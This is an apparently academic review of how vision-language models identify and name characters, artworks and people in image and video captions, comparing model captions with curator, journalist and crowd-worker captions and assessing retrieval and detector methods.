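For animated films, Gui and colleagues supplied the names in advance. They took the ten leading characters of each film from online databases and collected eight pictures of each, correcting the collection by hand where a web search had found the wrong character. Other programs then found and tracked the figures in a clip. For each tracked figure, the system compared five frames with every stored picture. It scored each character by averaging the three best matches in the best frame, then gave the figure the name of the highest-scoring character.

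The test used 40 clips from eight films. A standard face-recognition program reached an average precision of 45.3% for naming the characters in a clip. Using the stored pictures with DINOv2 raised this to 75.3%, and further training on each film's cast raised it to 81.8%. The extra training helped with lookalikes such as the two mammoths, but identical Minions in one shot remained a problem.

The system can pass the names to a captioning model by drawing a coloured box around each figure and listing which character each colour marks. The table shows how this affected Qwen2-VL-7B's audio descriptions (short narrations for blind viewers) of clips from 75 films. CRITIC measures whether the descriptions refer to the right characters, and a language model gave the overall rating, from 1 to 5.

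| Source of names | CRITIC | CIDEr | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 13.0 | 2.91 |
| Face recognition | 18.9 | 14.3 | 2.94 |
| Stored pictures of the cast | 30.1 | 15.5 | 2.96 |

The score for characters tripled, while the overall rating barely changed. The rating therefore understates the importance of names, which viewers who can't see the screen need to follow the plot.

Naming a character is much easier with a prepared cast than from memory, because the system chooses among ten names instead of thousands. But it can't name anyone outside the cast, and might give a minor character the name of a major one. Gui and colleagues therefore dropped matches below a minimum score for the descriptions. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), which uses actors' photographs to identify characters in long videos, is stricter. It names a face only if the face is close to one character and clearly closer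 to that character than to any other. Otherwise, it writes *Unknown* beside the face.

### Memory and new films

A model that has learned about a film in training may name its characters without following the clip. Gui, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined this risk in *As the Story Unfolds*, using a test built mainly on live-action films, so the results may not carry over to drawings. When the dialogue mentions a character's name, the model must pick the person in the clip with that name or answer that none of them has it. In *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, for example, a viewer can work out who Carrie is from who is speaking to whom, but a model that recognises the actress Andie MacDowell and remembers her role can answer without the dialogue.

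Memory of this kind can raise a score a lot. Suppose a model remembers 30% of the characters and can work out 55% of the rest from the clip. Its score would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 68.5%, although its real ability to follow a new film is only 55%. (In a test of recognition such as CAPability, memory is the very thing to measure, so it would not count as inflation.)

To check, the researchers added 159 questions about four films released between May and July 2026, after the training of the main models had ended. The new clips were harder, with more people to choose from, so even random guessing did worse. The last two columns below correct for this:

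adjusted score = (accuracy − guessing) / (100 − guessing)

| Model | Older films | New films | Older, adjusted | New, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.9% | 18.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.6% | 45.3% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.6% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | 72.8% | 64.8% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 82.5% | 80.5% | 0.75 | 0.76 |

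The open models' scores fell by 8 to 11 points, but the score from guessing fell by 11.5. Little of the drop remains after the correction, and with 159 questions, what remains could be chance. Gui and colleagues also attribute the drop to harder clips. The comparison therefore does not prove that memory inflated the older scores, though a test on older films alone could not have ruled that out.

The new films may not be entirely new to the models either. *Heartstopper Forever* continues a television series and has the same main cast, and the hero of *The Death of Robin Hood* appears in every model's training data. A film with unknown actors and an original story would be a stricter test.

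The same results contain clearer evidence about invented names. In 183 of the 1,582 questions about older films, the person mentioned was not among the visible faces. The published percentages imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered "none" in about 50 of these cases, Qwen3.5-9B in 27, and the fine-tuned model, the best open model overall, in only 17. In the rest, the models almost always gave the name to someone on screen. A captioning model that made the same error would give a visible character the name of an absent one mentioned in conversation.

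### Single-panel cartoons and caricature

The joke in a political cartoon often depends on who is shown. If a cartoon shows a prime minister steering a ship onto the rocks, the caption "a man in a captain's hat steers a ship onto the rocks" is true but misses the point. The artist may have exaggerated the nose and chin so much that the face no longer resembles a photograph of the person, though exaggeration can also make the person easier for people to recognise. A model that refuses to name people in photographs might also refuse to name them in caricatures, since these also depict real people.

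Many tests of cartoon humour avoid this difficulty by replacing the picture with words. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) gives models detailed written descriptions of cartoons from the *New Yorker* caption contest and the picture library Cartoonstock. The descriptions contain everything a reader needs to understand the caption, so the models don't have to recognise what is in the picture.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) does something similar with *New Yorker* cartoons, but GPT-4o wrote the descriptions. A model has to pick the funniest caption from a list containing one of the ten best-rated captions and several ranked around 1,000th. If GPT-4o described a famous person as "a man in a suit", the model answering the question could not recover the name, and a resulting wrong answer would count as a failure to understand humour.

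Tests that do include the image often cover only the joke. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) trains open models to reason about what is incongruous in a *New Yorker* cartoon and how the caption resolves it. This suits the magazine's caption contest, whose cartoons mostly show anonymous people and talking animals, but a model could become very good at this reasoning without learning to recognise politicians.

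*Humor in Pixels* (2025) has five tasks for online comics, including judging whether a comic is humorous, what each panel contributes and what style of humour the comic uses. None requires naming a character. Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) had F1 scores of at least 0.98 for detecting humour in comics with a recognised style of humour, but 0.31 and 0.17 respectively in comics without one. The models apparently classify almost any comic as humorous, so the high scores are weak evidence that they understand the humour.

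Research on satire is more relevant to the problem of names. *SatireDecoder* (Jiang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) treats identifying the people or things that a satirical image refers to as part of understanding it. It found that models often misread such images because they fail to connect the separate figures with the scene as a whole. *InsightVision* (2025), a Chinese test, has separate questions on visible content, background knowledge, symbols and implied meaning. On implied meaning, the best of the 16 models was still nearly 14% behind people. Separate questions are useful for caricature because they can distinguish a model that doesn't recognise the prime minister from one that recognises him but misses the joke.

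Printed names make characters easier to identify. *Studying Comics at Scale with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines how American comic books of 1938 to 1956 portrayed the US president. A program first searched the lettering for presidents' names and titles, and a vision model then read 1,082 pages and recorded who appeared and how. The model found real presidential references on 658 of them, after rejecting the presidents of companies, clubs and invented countries. Searching the lettering first is a sensible way to avoid invented names, since the text supports each identification. But a page with an unlabelled caricature of Franklin Roosevelt, recognisable only by his cigarette holder and grin, would probably never have reached the model. No second person has yet checked the model's judgements of how the presidents were portrayed, so the study can't show how well the model reads a caricature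 even when the name is on the page.

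## Model captions and human captions of the same images

A person who captions a reproduction of *The Milkmaid* with the right title may have recognised the painting or copied the title from its label. People who write captions start with very different information, although studies often treat human captions as a single standard. A museum curator has the catalogue. A journalist usually knows who is in a news photograph because someone at the event recorded the names. A crowd worker, who earns a small sum online for each caption, normally receives only the image and some instructions.

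A model that receives only the image will nearly always do worse on titles and dates than a curator with a catalogue, so comparing the two mainly shows how useful the catalogue is. Comparing the model with a crowd worker is fairer, but crowd workers rarely name anyone, so this mostly tests how well the model describes what is visible. If researchers also give the model the catalogue entry or news article, it may have copied a correct name from that text.

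### Writers from the culture shown

Even without a record to consult, someone from the place where a photograph was taken may recognise a festival or a dish that an outsider would describe in general words. In *The Power of Many* (Bai, Borah and colleagues, 2024), nine such people, three each from China, India and Romania, captioned pictures from three collections: GeoDE (everyday objects from around the world), GD-VCR (film scenes from several regions) and CVQA (culturally specific photographs).

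The writers were told to describe the first thing they noticed and then any food, clothing, traditions, rituals or behaviour, in 50 to 200 words. The sample caption identifies a masked figure as a performer of *Capra*, a Romanian goat dance for New Year's Eve. The writers drew on both the pictures and a lifetime's knowledge of one culture.

Bai and colleagues compared these captions with captions from LLaVA-1.5-13b, an open model from 2023, and from their own system, MosAIC. MosAIC uses five copies of LLaVA-1.5-13b. One copy generates questions about the image. Three others take the roles of a person from China, one from India and one from Romania, and generate a discussion of the image over three rounds. The fifth condenses the discussion into a caption.

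Three annotators checked captions of 90 images, 30 for each culture, for invented content, mislabelled objects and mistakes about the culture. They found 94.5% of the human captions correct, compared with 64.56% for LLaVA-1.5-13b and 60.2% for MosAIC. The two systems differ by about four captions in 90, which could be chance, but the 30-point gap between people and models is far too large to be chance.

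The annotators may have been somewhat biased towards the human captions, which they would often have recognized even without labels. In a separate test, people could tell LLaVA's captions from human ones 87.9% of the time, partly because the human captions were more casual and direct.

The most common errors were naming the wrong country or object, miscounting people, and giving descriptions too general to be useful. One caption placed a Romanian building with a clock tower in India, and another linked a picture from India to Chinese sweet and sour pork. Another described sliced black pudding as chocolate cake with white frosting. LLaVA associated the bells in an Indian scene with Christmas, although they have a religious meaning there.

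The human writers probably found it easier to avoid naming the wrong country. They likely captioned only pictures linked to their own culture, which would have given them a strong hint about where each one came from that the models lacked. The hint would not have helped the writers recognise black pudding, however.

The discussion between the copies of LLaVA added cultural content to the captions but did not make them more accurate. Bai and colleagues counted how many different words from a list of cultural terms appeared in each caption. MosAIC's captions averaged 26.0 such words, compared with 14.6 for LLaVA alone. On the CVQA pictures, people used about 15 per caption, roughly as many as LLaVA, but were right much more often.

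The count includes cultural terms even when they don't fit the picture. In one example, the caption after three rounds of discussion correctly described a seeded loaf as Romanian bread, but after four rounds it called the loaf *nian gao*, a Chinese rice cake. Bai and colleagues think that one copy's mistakes influence the others and grow as the discussion continues. This would explain why MosAIC did worst on the everyday objects in GeoDE, where its captions were correct 40 points less often than the human ones, compared with 25 points for LLaVA alone. The copies were instructed to look for cultural meaning even in pictures that have little of it, such as one of a city bus.

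### Photographs taken by blind people

LLaVA-1.5 is now very old, but a test of newer open models found a similar problem with names. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) used photographs from VizWiz, a collection of pictures that blind people took in daily life. Crowd workers had captioned the photographs from the image alone. The earlier *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations* (2024) found cultural content that these captions had missed and produced new captions for 324 of the images, which span 60 cultures.

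The original caption of one photograph describes "a stork with Asian symbols on a silver coin". The new caption identifies a South Korean 500-won coin with a red-crowned crane. A model's caption mentions a bird in flight and inscriptions that "hint at its cultural significance", which is true but would not tell a blind person what the coin is worth.

Karamolegkou and colleagues scored nine open models with RefCLIPScore, a version of CLIPScore that also compares each caption with human reference captions. The first column gives the scores on 500 ordinary VizWiz images, and the second the scores on the cultural set.

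| Model | Ordinary set | Cultural set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| Idefics3 | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 75.0 | 72.8 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 71.9 | 62.6 |
| PaliGemma | 81.0 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.3 | 52.2 |
| Molmo | 70.9 | 47.4 |

Five models scored about the same on both sets, while PaliGemma, LLaVA-1.6 and Molmo lost 20 points or more. Missing names are unlikely to be the main reason for such large drops, because a CLIP-based score changes little when a caption lacks one name. Something else probably changed too, perhaps the length or form of these models' captions.

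Karamolegkou and colleagues inspected 100 captions from the two models with the highest RefCLIPScore on the cultural set. About a third (31% for Qwen2-VL and 33% for Idefics3) described the scene correctly but generically, leaving out details that people who knew the culture considered important, such as the name of a symbol or a cultural figure, or writing in another language.

These omissions matter to the people who took the photographs. Karamolegkou and colleagues also surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, and 87% used or would use AI for visual help. Inaccuracy was a major complaint, and many found it hard to check whether descriptions were right. A generic caption doesn't mislead them, but they may not realise that it leaves something out.

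### Museum descriptions of the same objects

*Polytropos* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares model descriptions of 230 museum objects with texts by curators, who write with the object's record in front of them. The full test has 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and the J. Paul Getty Museum in Los Angeles, but only 230 have a museum text.

The models also had part of the record. They received photographs of each object with its catalogue data, and instructions to write a short description as a museum curator would. One description names Wang Jian as the painter of a Chinese landscape album, but the supplied material included that attribution. Polytropos therefore tests what a model writes when it already has some of the facts, rather than whether it can recognise an object.

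Jiang and colleagues started with six open models and nine closed ones, but kept only those whose descriptions were complete and coherent for more than 90% of objects. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B was the only open model that passed. Only 33.6% of Qwen3-VL-32B's descriptions passed, which is surprisingly low for a strong model. Automatic checks decided which descriptions passed, and no people validated those decisions, so the low rate may reflect cut-off answers or problems with the checks more than the quality of Qwen3-VL's writing.

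#### Recognising the object from its description

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a description pointed to one particular object by giving it to a separate language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, without a picture or access to a catalogue. They asked whether the model could identify the specific museum object, not merely its type, maker, style or culture. If it answered yes, they counted an identity as "claimed". They also asked it for as much of the title, museum and catalogue number as it could give.

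The researchers then compared each claimed identity with the official catalogue. They counted it as "verified" if the catalogue number was right and the museum was compatible, or if both the museum and a distinctive, non-generic title matched. A contradictory museum or catalogue number ruled out a match.

Neither figure counts the names in the description. GPT-6.1 Sol could fail to recognise an obscure vase from a description that gives its correct title, or identify a famous statue from a good description that omits its title.

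The published percentages correspond to these numbers of descriptions out of 230:

| Writer | Claimed | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 29 (12.6%) | 17 (7.4%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini (closed) | 29 (12.6%) | 14 (6.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 29 (12.6%) | 14 (6.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | 18 (7.8%) | 11 (4.8%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 30 (13.0%) | 10 (4.3%) |
| Museum | 75 (32.6%) | 22 (9.6%) |

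Jiang and colleagues emphasise the first column and conclude that museum texts point to particular objects far more often. The second column supports this much less strongly, because the museum texts led to only five more verified identities than LLaVA-OneVision's descriptions, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 75 identities claimed from museum texts, 13 failed the check and 40 came with too little information to confirm. A curator's text may simply sound as if it describes a unique object. Museums also publish these texts online, so GPT-6.1 Sol might have recognised the wording from its training.

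#### Drawing the object from its description

In the main experiment, an image generator drew each object from its description alone, and GPT-4.1 mini then named the culture from the drawing. Descriptions by the open model LLaVA-OneVision and texts by the museum's curators gave nearly the same results. The answer matched the museum's record for 52.6% of the drawings made from the model's descriptions, 52.2% of those made from the curators' texts, and 53.0% of the original photographs.

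Across the full set, GPT-4.1 mini claimed to recognise the specific object in only 0.49% of the drawings made from model descriptions. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions preserve the culture but lose the individual object. However, GPT-4.1 mini claimed to recognise the object in only 10 of the 374 original photographs (2.67%), so the test can't show much about what the descriptions lost. Also, even a perfect paragraph would rarely let a generator redraw the exact pattern on a particular vase.

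The low score for American objects shows how much information a catalogue can add to a photograph. The museums record 99 of the 100 objects from the Americas as American, but GPT-4.1 mini gave a matching culture for only 25 of the photographs. Many American works follow European styles, so someone without the record might reasonably call them European. In one case, two models both described an object as American, but GPT-4.1 mini classified one of the drawings made from their descriptions as European Rococo.

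Individual descriptions show the loss of detail more clearly. One describes a figure in a Chinese wall painting as facing forwards, although human readers interpreted it as a Buddha seen from behind. Another calls the yellow lettering on a Japanese print gold. A third describes stone panels as "executed in ink on stone", while the account supplied with the object attributes the pattern to the stone itself. All three descriptions sound like museum writing. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

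The instructions may have encouraged general statements. They prioritized cultural significance over visual form and told the models not to describe everything visible, though they also required at least one detail specific to the object. With a simpler prompt, a model might include more of the details that distinguish one lion or vase from another.

### Where models match people

Models do best against people who write from the image alone. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared captions by 14 models with the long human descriptions in DOCCI, the collection of everyday scenes that Gordon and colleagues also used. Annotators chose the better of two captions of the same image without knowing who had written them. Their instructions were to reward accuracy and useful detail and to penalise invented objects heavily.

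After more than 6,000 votes, GPT-4o ranked level with or slightly above the human writers. Most open models ranked well below, including the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The much smaller InternVL2-26B did unusually well, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its large vision encoder. These models date from 2024, so the gap between open and closed models may have narrowed since.

Annotators favored specific descriptions, but not necessarily names. For a mural on a building, they preferred a caption that mentioned "possibly a deity or spiritual figure" to one that mentioned only a woman. Neither caption named the figure. The annotators were graduate students in language processing, and without a record of the mural they might not have known whether a confident name was wrong.

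#### Complex social scenes

Many everyday photographs are easy to describe because little happens in them. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) added 100 film stills that require some understanding of people's behaviour. In one, a nurse laughs while injecting a boy who is both laughing and yelping with pain. A 2017 model described the still as a boy in a baseball hat and a man. A later model recognised the injection and the boy's lively reaction.

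Crowd workers wrote 20 descriptions of each still and of each of 100 ordinary COCO photographs. Another 50 people voted for the description that best matched each image, and the winner became the gold standard. The researchers then took the four descriptions with the most votes and the four with the fewest from the remaining 19, so that they could compare the models with both good and poor human performance.

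They scored each description by its cosine similarity to the gold standard, using vectors from a GPT or Gemini model. They tested four models from 2017 to 2022 and five newer ones: GPT-4, Gemini, a model they call GPT4-o1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

The older models did about as well as the lowest-ranked people on the COCO photographs, but significantly worse than them on the film stills. All five newer models came close to the highest-ranked people on both sets and on another 100 pictures that the researchers had never put online. Memory of famous films therefore can't explain their results.

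Murlidaran and Eckstein also looked for objects that a model had failed to detect, misidentified, invented, or recognised but left out. The newer models made almost none of these four types of error. Gemini still mistook a wall lamp for a second gun, for example, and left a hospital ward out of its description, although it identified the ward when asked. Liu and colleagues called this kind of omission "know but cannot tell", but here it involved a place that anyone could recognise.

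The best current models can therefore summarise what is happening in a picture about as well as a good crowd worker. For several reasons, the result can't be extended to names or to open models:

- All five newer models are closed.
- The prompt was to guess what was happening in one sentence and avoid objects that don't help to explain it. It did not request names.
- An object counted as relevant only if the gold-standard description mentioned it, so anything that description left out could not count as an omission.

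A model that named the film and its characters might even have scored lower, because the crowd workers were asked only to describe what was happening.

The score has limits too. Murlidaran and Eckstein checked that it agreed with human ratings, but they used descriptions by three of the older models, and these often missed the point of the scene entirely. The check doesn't show that the score can distinguish a very good description from one with a single serious mistake. Descriptions with none of the errors they looked for averaged only 0.71, so a correct description can be far from the gold standard just because it uses other words or mentions other things.

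### News captions and what readers prefer

A journalist can name people readers would not recognise. In *Understanding Human Heuristics in Context-Sensitive Image Captioning*, Jiang, Dale and Lu (2025) compared the original captions of 136 photographs from Voice of America, an international news broadcaster funded by the US government, with captions by GPT-4V, a closed model from 2023. GPT-4V captioned each photograph twice, once from the image alone and once from the image and the accompanying article. They prompted it to write about 25 words in the broadcaster's style, to match the journalists' captions.

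The 378 participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the first experiment, 192 of them chose the caption they would use if they were journalists. In the second, 186 others tried to identify the caption written by AI. Each participant saw either all the photographs with their articles or all of them without, and compared the journalist's caption with the GPT-4V caption written from the same material.

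When neither the participants nor GPT-4V had the article, participants chose GPT-4V's caption over the journalist's 53.5% of the time. With the article, they chose it 61.3% of the time. In the second experiment, participants without the article mistook GPT-4V's caption for the journalist's in only about 29% of cases, while those with the article did no better than chance at telling the two apart. Without the article, people could therefore usually identify the journalist's caption, but they didn't favour it.

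GPT-4V's captions named fewer people and places than human captions did. Jiang, Dale and Lu used a program to count the names in each caption relative to its length, then estimated how the counts related to the odds that GPT-4V had written the caption. Each one-standard-deviation increase in mentions of people, groups and organisations multiplied those odds by 0.48. For places, the figure was 0.69.

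This result combines the captions written with and without the article, and GPT-4V gave many more names when it had the article. The captions that readers preferred may therefore have contained almost as many names as the journalists' captions. The selection of photographs also made the gap between GPT-4V's captions and the journalists' look smaller. Before the experiments, the researchers compared each journalist's caption with GPT-4V's image-only caption and removed the pair if just one of the two contained concrete details such as names. The removed pairs would have included the photographs where GPT-4V omitted a name that the journalist gave.

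No one checked whether the names in GPT-4V's captions were correct. A participant with only the photograph often could not have known, and even the article might not make clear which of two officials was standing on the left. The preference for GPT-4V's captions is therefore not evidence that they were more accurate. Participants seem to have responded to other qualities, and their choices were more closely linked to caption length than to the number of people named.

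CLIPScore gave the opposite result, scoring GPT-4V's caption higher for only 36% of the photographs without the article and 26% with it. Neither CLIPScore nor the readers' votes can show whether a caption names the right person.

### How human captions fail

Omissions are the easiest failures to find because several people can caption the same picture. *Describing Common Human Visual Actions in Images* (2015) reproduces five COCO captions of one street scene. Four mention an officer, but only one of those mentions the two-wheeled motorised vehicle the officer is riding. The fifth describes a man in a yellow jacket and doesn't mention the officer. Each writer chose a different part of the scene, as people do when they have only one sentence.

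Long descriptions leave out less but are still incomplete. Cheng and colleagues found that even the carefully written DOCCI descriptions sometimes missed details that GPT-4o included. If such a description is the only reference, a model can lose points for mentioning something that is in the image.

Two of the COCO captions also seem to contradict each other. One describes a man "reading a paper", while the other describes a man in a yellow jacket looking at his phone. If they describe the same man, at least one caption is wrong. A model's caption could get credit for either version if it is scored against all five references.

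People also disagree about which caption is better. In the CapArena study, two annotators judging the same pair of captions agreed 78% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different views of what matters in a picture rather than to carelessness. For example, an annotator who cares about names and one who cares about composition could reasonably choose different captions of the same painting.

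There is much less research on wrong names in human captions. In one small example, the writer of the Korean coin caption called a red-crowned crane a stork, evidently recognising a long-legged bird but not the species. If that caption were the reference in a test of models, a caption that correctly identified the crane would contradict it. Nine native writers wrote the human captions for MosAIC. The annotators still rejected 5.5% of these captions, but Bai and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected ones had a wrong name.

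Curators and journalists can make a different kind of error, because they often copy names from a record. If a catalogue has an outdated attribution or a photographer has mixed up two officials, the caption will repeat the mistake however carefully its writer looks at the picture. The KnowCap annotators could have made similar errors, because they received each picture's keyword in advance.

None of these studies measured how often people could name the subject without help. A crowd worker might well recognise *The Milkmaid* less often than Qwen3-VL does, and most people would be unable to name an obscure game character. When a human caption has the right name and a model's caption doesn't, the person may simply have had better information.

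## Ways to get names right

A captioning system can take a painting's title from a catalogue, as a curator does. If there is no record, it can search for the picture, use a detector trained on a known cast of characters, or change how the model uses the image. If the name is still doubtful, the system can mark it as uncertain or use a general word instead. Each of these methods prevents invented names, omitted names or both, but researchers have hardly tested several of them on names.

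### Taking the name from a catalogue

The safest method is to have software copy the title and artist from the collection's record and have the model describe only what is visible. This prevents both invented and omitted titles, as long as the record is accurate and matched to the correct picture.

In *CANVAS*, Nagarajan (2026) recommends this approach after studying audio descriptions of art for people who are blind or have low vision. Nagarajan used an automated workflow to send 50 well-known works to three closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a synthetic voice to read out the results. The workflow prompted the models for two or three sentences on colours, textures, mood and what the art is about, but not for the title.

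Only 7 of the 150 descriptions identified the work or its subject in a way that required recognition. For Leonardo's *Last Supper*, Gemini named Christ and his disciples, while GPT-5 Mini described a robed figure in red with companions. (Nagarajan did not count titles that simply describe the picture, such as *The Scream*.)

Even those seven may not show recognition, because every file name contained the work's title, as in "Las-Meninas.jpg", and the prompt referred to the file. Nagarajan therefore advises neutral file names. These could also keep the description closer to the picture, since a model that receives a famous title may describe the work from memory. But Hayashi and colleagues found that models recalled many more facts about an artwork when the prompt included its title. A museum that wants both a visual description and some history could request them separately and supply the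 title only for the history.

The descriptions rarely expressed doubt. Words such as "seems" or "may" appeared in 8% of those by Gemini and GPT-5 Mini and 10% of those by Claude. The true share may be lower, because the count included "as if", which often introduces a comparison. Nagarajan did not measure accuracy, and the confidence may often have been justified with such famous works. It would be riskier with obscure works, especially for listeners who can't check the picture.

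The 150 narrated descriptions cost $5.10, or 3.4 cents each. That excludes the sighted reviewer Nagarajan recommends for every description, who would probably cost far more than the models. Nagarajan did not test any of these recommendations.

### Looking the picture up

Many pictures have no convenient record to copy from. According to *ArtSeek*, only 13,626 of the 116,475 artworks in one large art database link to Wikidata, a public database of facts. ArtSeek therefore starts from the image alone.

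Its developers first divided English Wikipedia's pages on visual art into about 8.2 million fragments, each consisting of a paragraph and any images above it on the page. When a user asks about a painting, the system takes these steps:

1. A classifier predicts the artist, genre, style, medium and subject, and lists them on an "artwork card" with a confidence for each.
2. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B receives the painting, the card and the question, and writes a search query. It can attach the painting to the query.
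3. A smaller model, ColQwen2, turns the query into vectors, which the system compares with stored vectors for the fragments. A quick comparison selects 100 fragments, and a more detailed one keeps the best ten.
4. Qwen2.5-VL-32B receives those ten fragments, including their images, and either searches again or writes the answer.

The score for a query q and a fragment d is

S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

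For each query vector qᵢ, the system finds the most similar fragment vector dⱼ, then adds up these highest similarities. If the query includes the painting, ColQwen2 processes the image and the words together but keeps only the word vectors. In "Who is the man on the horse?", the vector for "man" can therefore carry information about the man in this painting.

In a trial with 10,000 fragments, this method ranked the right fragment first in 38.4% of searches. The full collection requires a shortcut that stores only nine vectors per fragment for the quick comparison, and with this shortcut the share fell to 23.9%.

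The developers compared ArtSeek with Qwen2.5-VL-32B on its own, using five sets of questions about paintings. Another open model, phi-4, scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the average scores and the share of paintings with a page in ArtSeek's collection.

| Test | Paintings covered | Qwen alone | Qwen with retrieval | Full ArtSeek, with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtPedia-VQA | 85.8% | 0.535 | 0.774 | 0.722 |
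| LICNHeldOut | 53.3% | 1.010 | 1.086 | 1.197 |
| AQUA | 10.4% | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.896 |
| ArtCurate-AIC | 10.3% | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.093 |
| ArtQuest | 8.9% | 0.937 | 0.828 | 0.914 |

The full system helped only where the collection covered most of the paintings. On the last three tests, its differences from Qwen alone could be due to chance.

Retrieval also improved scores on ArtPedia-VQA questions about paintings that Qwen could not identify. When the developers asked Qwen to name 326 paintings from the images alone, it gave the right title for 22.4% and the right artist for 37.4%. It got neither right for 180 paintings, and retrieval raised the average score on questions about those by 0.20 points.

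However, most of the questions are about other facts, and the results for names are less encouraging. On ArtQuest, ArtSeek gave the right title for 12.0% of paintings, compared with 11.5% for Qwen alone, and the right artist for 14.6%, compared with 13.5%. With 200 paintings, ArtSeek got one more title and about two more artists right. The collection covered few of these paintings, so ArtSeek might do better at naming well-documented works.

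A search can also fail when the information is available. For about half of the ArtPedia questions, the search found none of the evidence needed for the answer. When the developers added the right answer to the query, the share fell to a tenth. Often the model had not recognised enough in the painting to write a useful query. "What is the figure on the left holding?" is a poor search query, but a model that recognises the object as a martyr's palm can search for saints who carry one.

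Retrieval can also replace a right answer or an omitted name with a wrong one. Without retrieval, Qwen named the right museum for a painting by Bernardo Bellotto, but ArtSeek found a page about another Bellotto painting, in Moscow, and gave that painting's museum instead. Qwen responded that it could not identify the battle in a painting by Jan Martszen de Jonge, a Dutch artist active in the first half of the seventeenth century. ArtSeek wrongly named the Battle of Ekeren, which took place more than fifty years later, in 1703.

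For a painting outside the collection, Qwen named the wrong museum and ArtSeek declined to answer. Wrong answers and refusals both score 0, so the averages can't show whether ArtSeek reduces invented names overall. On the well-covered tests, retrieval corrected about two answers for every one it made wrong. On the other tests, it corrected about as many as it made wrong.

Comparing the pictures more strictly might prevent mistakes like the one with the Bellotto. *Beyond Vision* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2025) searches for similar images, then ranks them by how well their details line up geometrically with those in the original. It takes names and background from articles linked to the matching images. Two different views by the same painter may have a similar style, but their buildings should not line up. *SAKE* (2026) has a model pick out distinctive features in the search results and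 look for them in the original image. If the model can't find them, it must conclude that the person or thing is not visible.

ArtSeek took a median of 11.8 seconds per answer, compared with 6.5 seconds for Qwen alone. Someone also has to build and store the collection, and its gaps limit which names the system can find.

#### Looking up context for a known painting

*A-MAR* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses retrieval to explain paintings. The prompt already gives the title, artist and date, so the system adds context and does not need to find the name. A model first plans the answer as a series of steps and notes the evidence each step needs, such as a visible detail or a fact about the period. The system then searches once for everything in the plan.

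They tested it on 227 questions that require several steps of reasoning, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored the answers from 1 to 5. The open model Mistral Large 3 scored 2.61 without retrieval and 2.66 with an ordinary search based on the question. It scored 3.36 when it planned the search from the text alone and 3.65 with the full system. Planning helped much more than ordinary retrieval. Claude had also drafted the questions and reference answers, so it may have favoured answers similar to its own.

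A-MAR could reduce mistakes about the people, places and movements connected with a painting, but Wang and colleagues do not count wrong names separately. The system needs an extra model call for planning, and if the prompt contained a wrong title, it would probably write a convincing explanation based on that title.

#### Linking figures to a database

Other systems try to identify the figures in a painting. *KARAMEL* (Scaringi, Sierra-Múnera and colleagues, 2026) ranks Wikidata entries by how well they match a painting and a text about it. The ranking also uses relations between entries, such as a person's relatives or a city's location. It can choose the wrong entry but can't invent a person who isn't in Wikidata. It also needs the text, which in the experiments was a summary of the painting's Wikipedia article, so it would be of little use for an unidentified picture.

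*ExpArt-KG* (2026) builds a network of facts from Hayashi and colleagues' collection of artwork explanations. It leaves out highly ambiguous terms that match several Wikidata entries. This should prevent some mix-ups, but it may also exclude titles that many paintings share, such as *The Last Supper*.

### Training a detector for a known cast

A film has few named characters, so even a small model can learn to recognise them. *VIVECaption*, a paper from Adobe, tested this on *Sprite Fright*, an open-source animated film with seven main characters. In one example of the errors it aimed to prevent, a model had mistakenly called the heroine, Ellie, by another character's name, Victoria.

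The team took 2,161 frames from the film, a quarter of a second apart, and sorted them into 310 groups of similar images. They hand-labelled the characters in one frame from each group, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 80% of the labelled frames to list the characters present and tested it on the rest. In the full system, this detector passes its list to a larger open model, InternVL3-38B, which writes the caption.

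| Detector size | Precision, before → after | Recall, before → after | Mistakes per frame, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.46 → 0.91 | 0.52 → 0.87 | 2.05 → 0.34 |
| 7 billion | 0.71 → 0.92 | 0.64 → 0.93 | 0.87 → 0.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.75 → 0.91 | 0.75 → 0.94 | 0.50 → 0.23 |

Fine-tuning reduced both wrong and missing names, and precision and recall rose at every model size. The team's formulas swap false positives and false negatives, so the precision and recall figures may be switched. The smallest model gained the most and nearly matched the largest after fine-tuning.

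The captions improved too. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how well they described the characters in 300 other frames. The average rating was 3.89 out of 10 without a detector, 4.48 with the original 7-billion-parameter detector and 5.44 with the fine-tuned one. This rating covers poses, expressions and positions as well as names, so it doesn't measure how many names in the captions were right.

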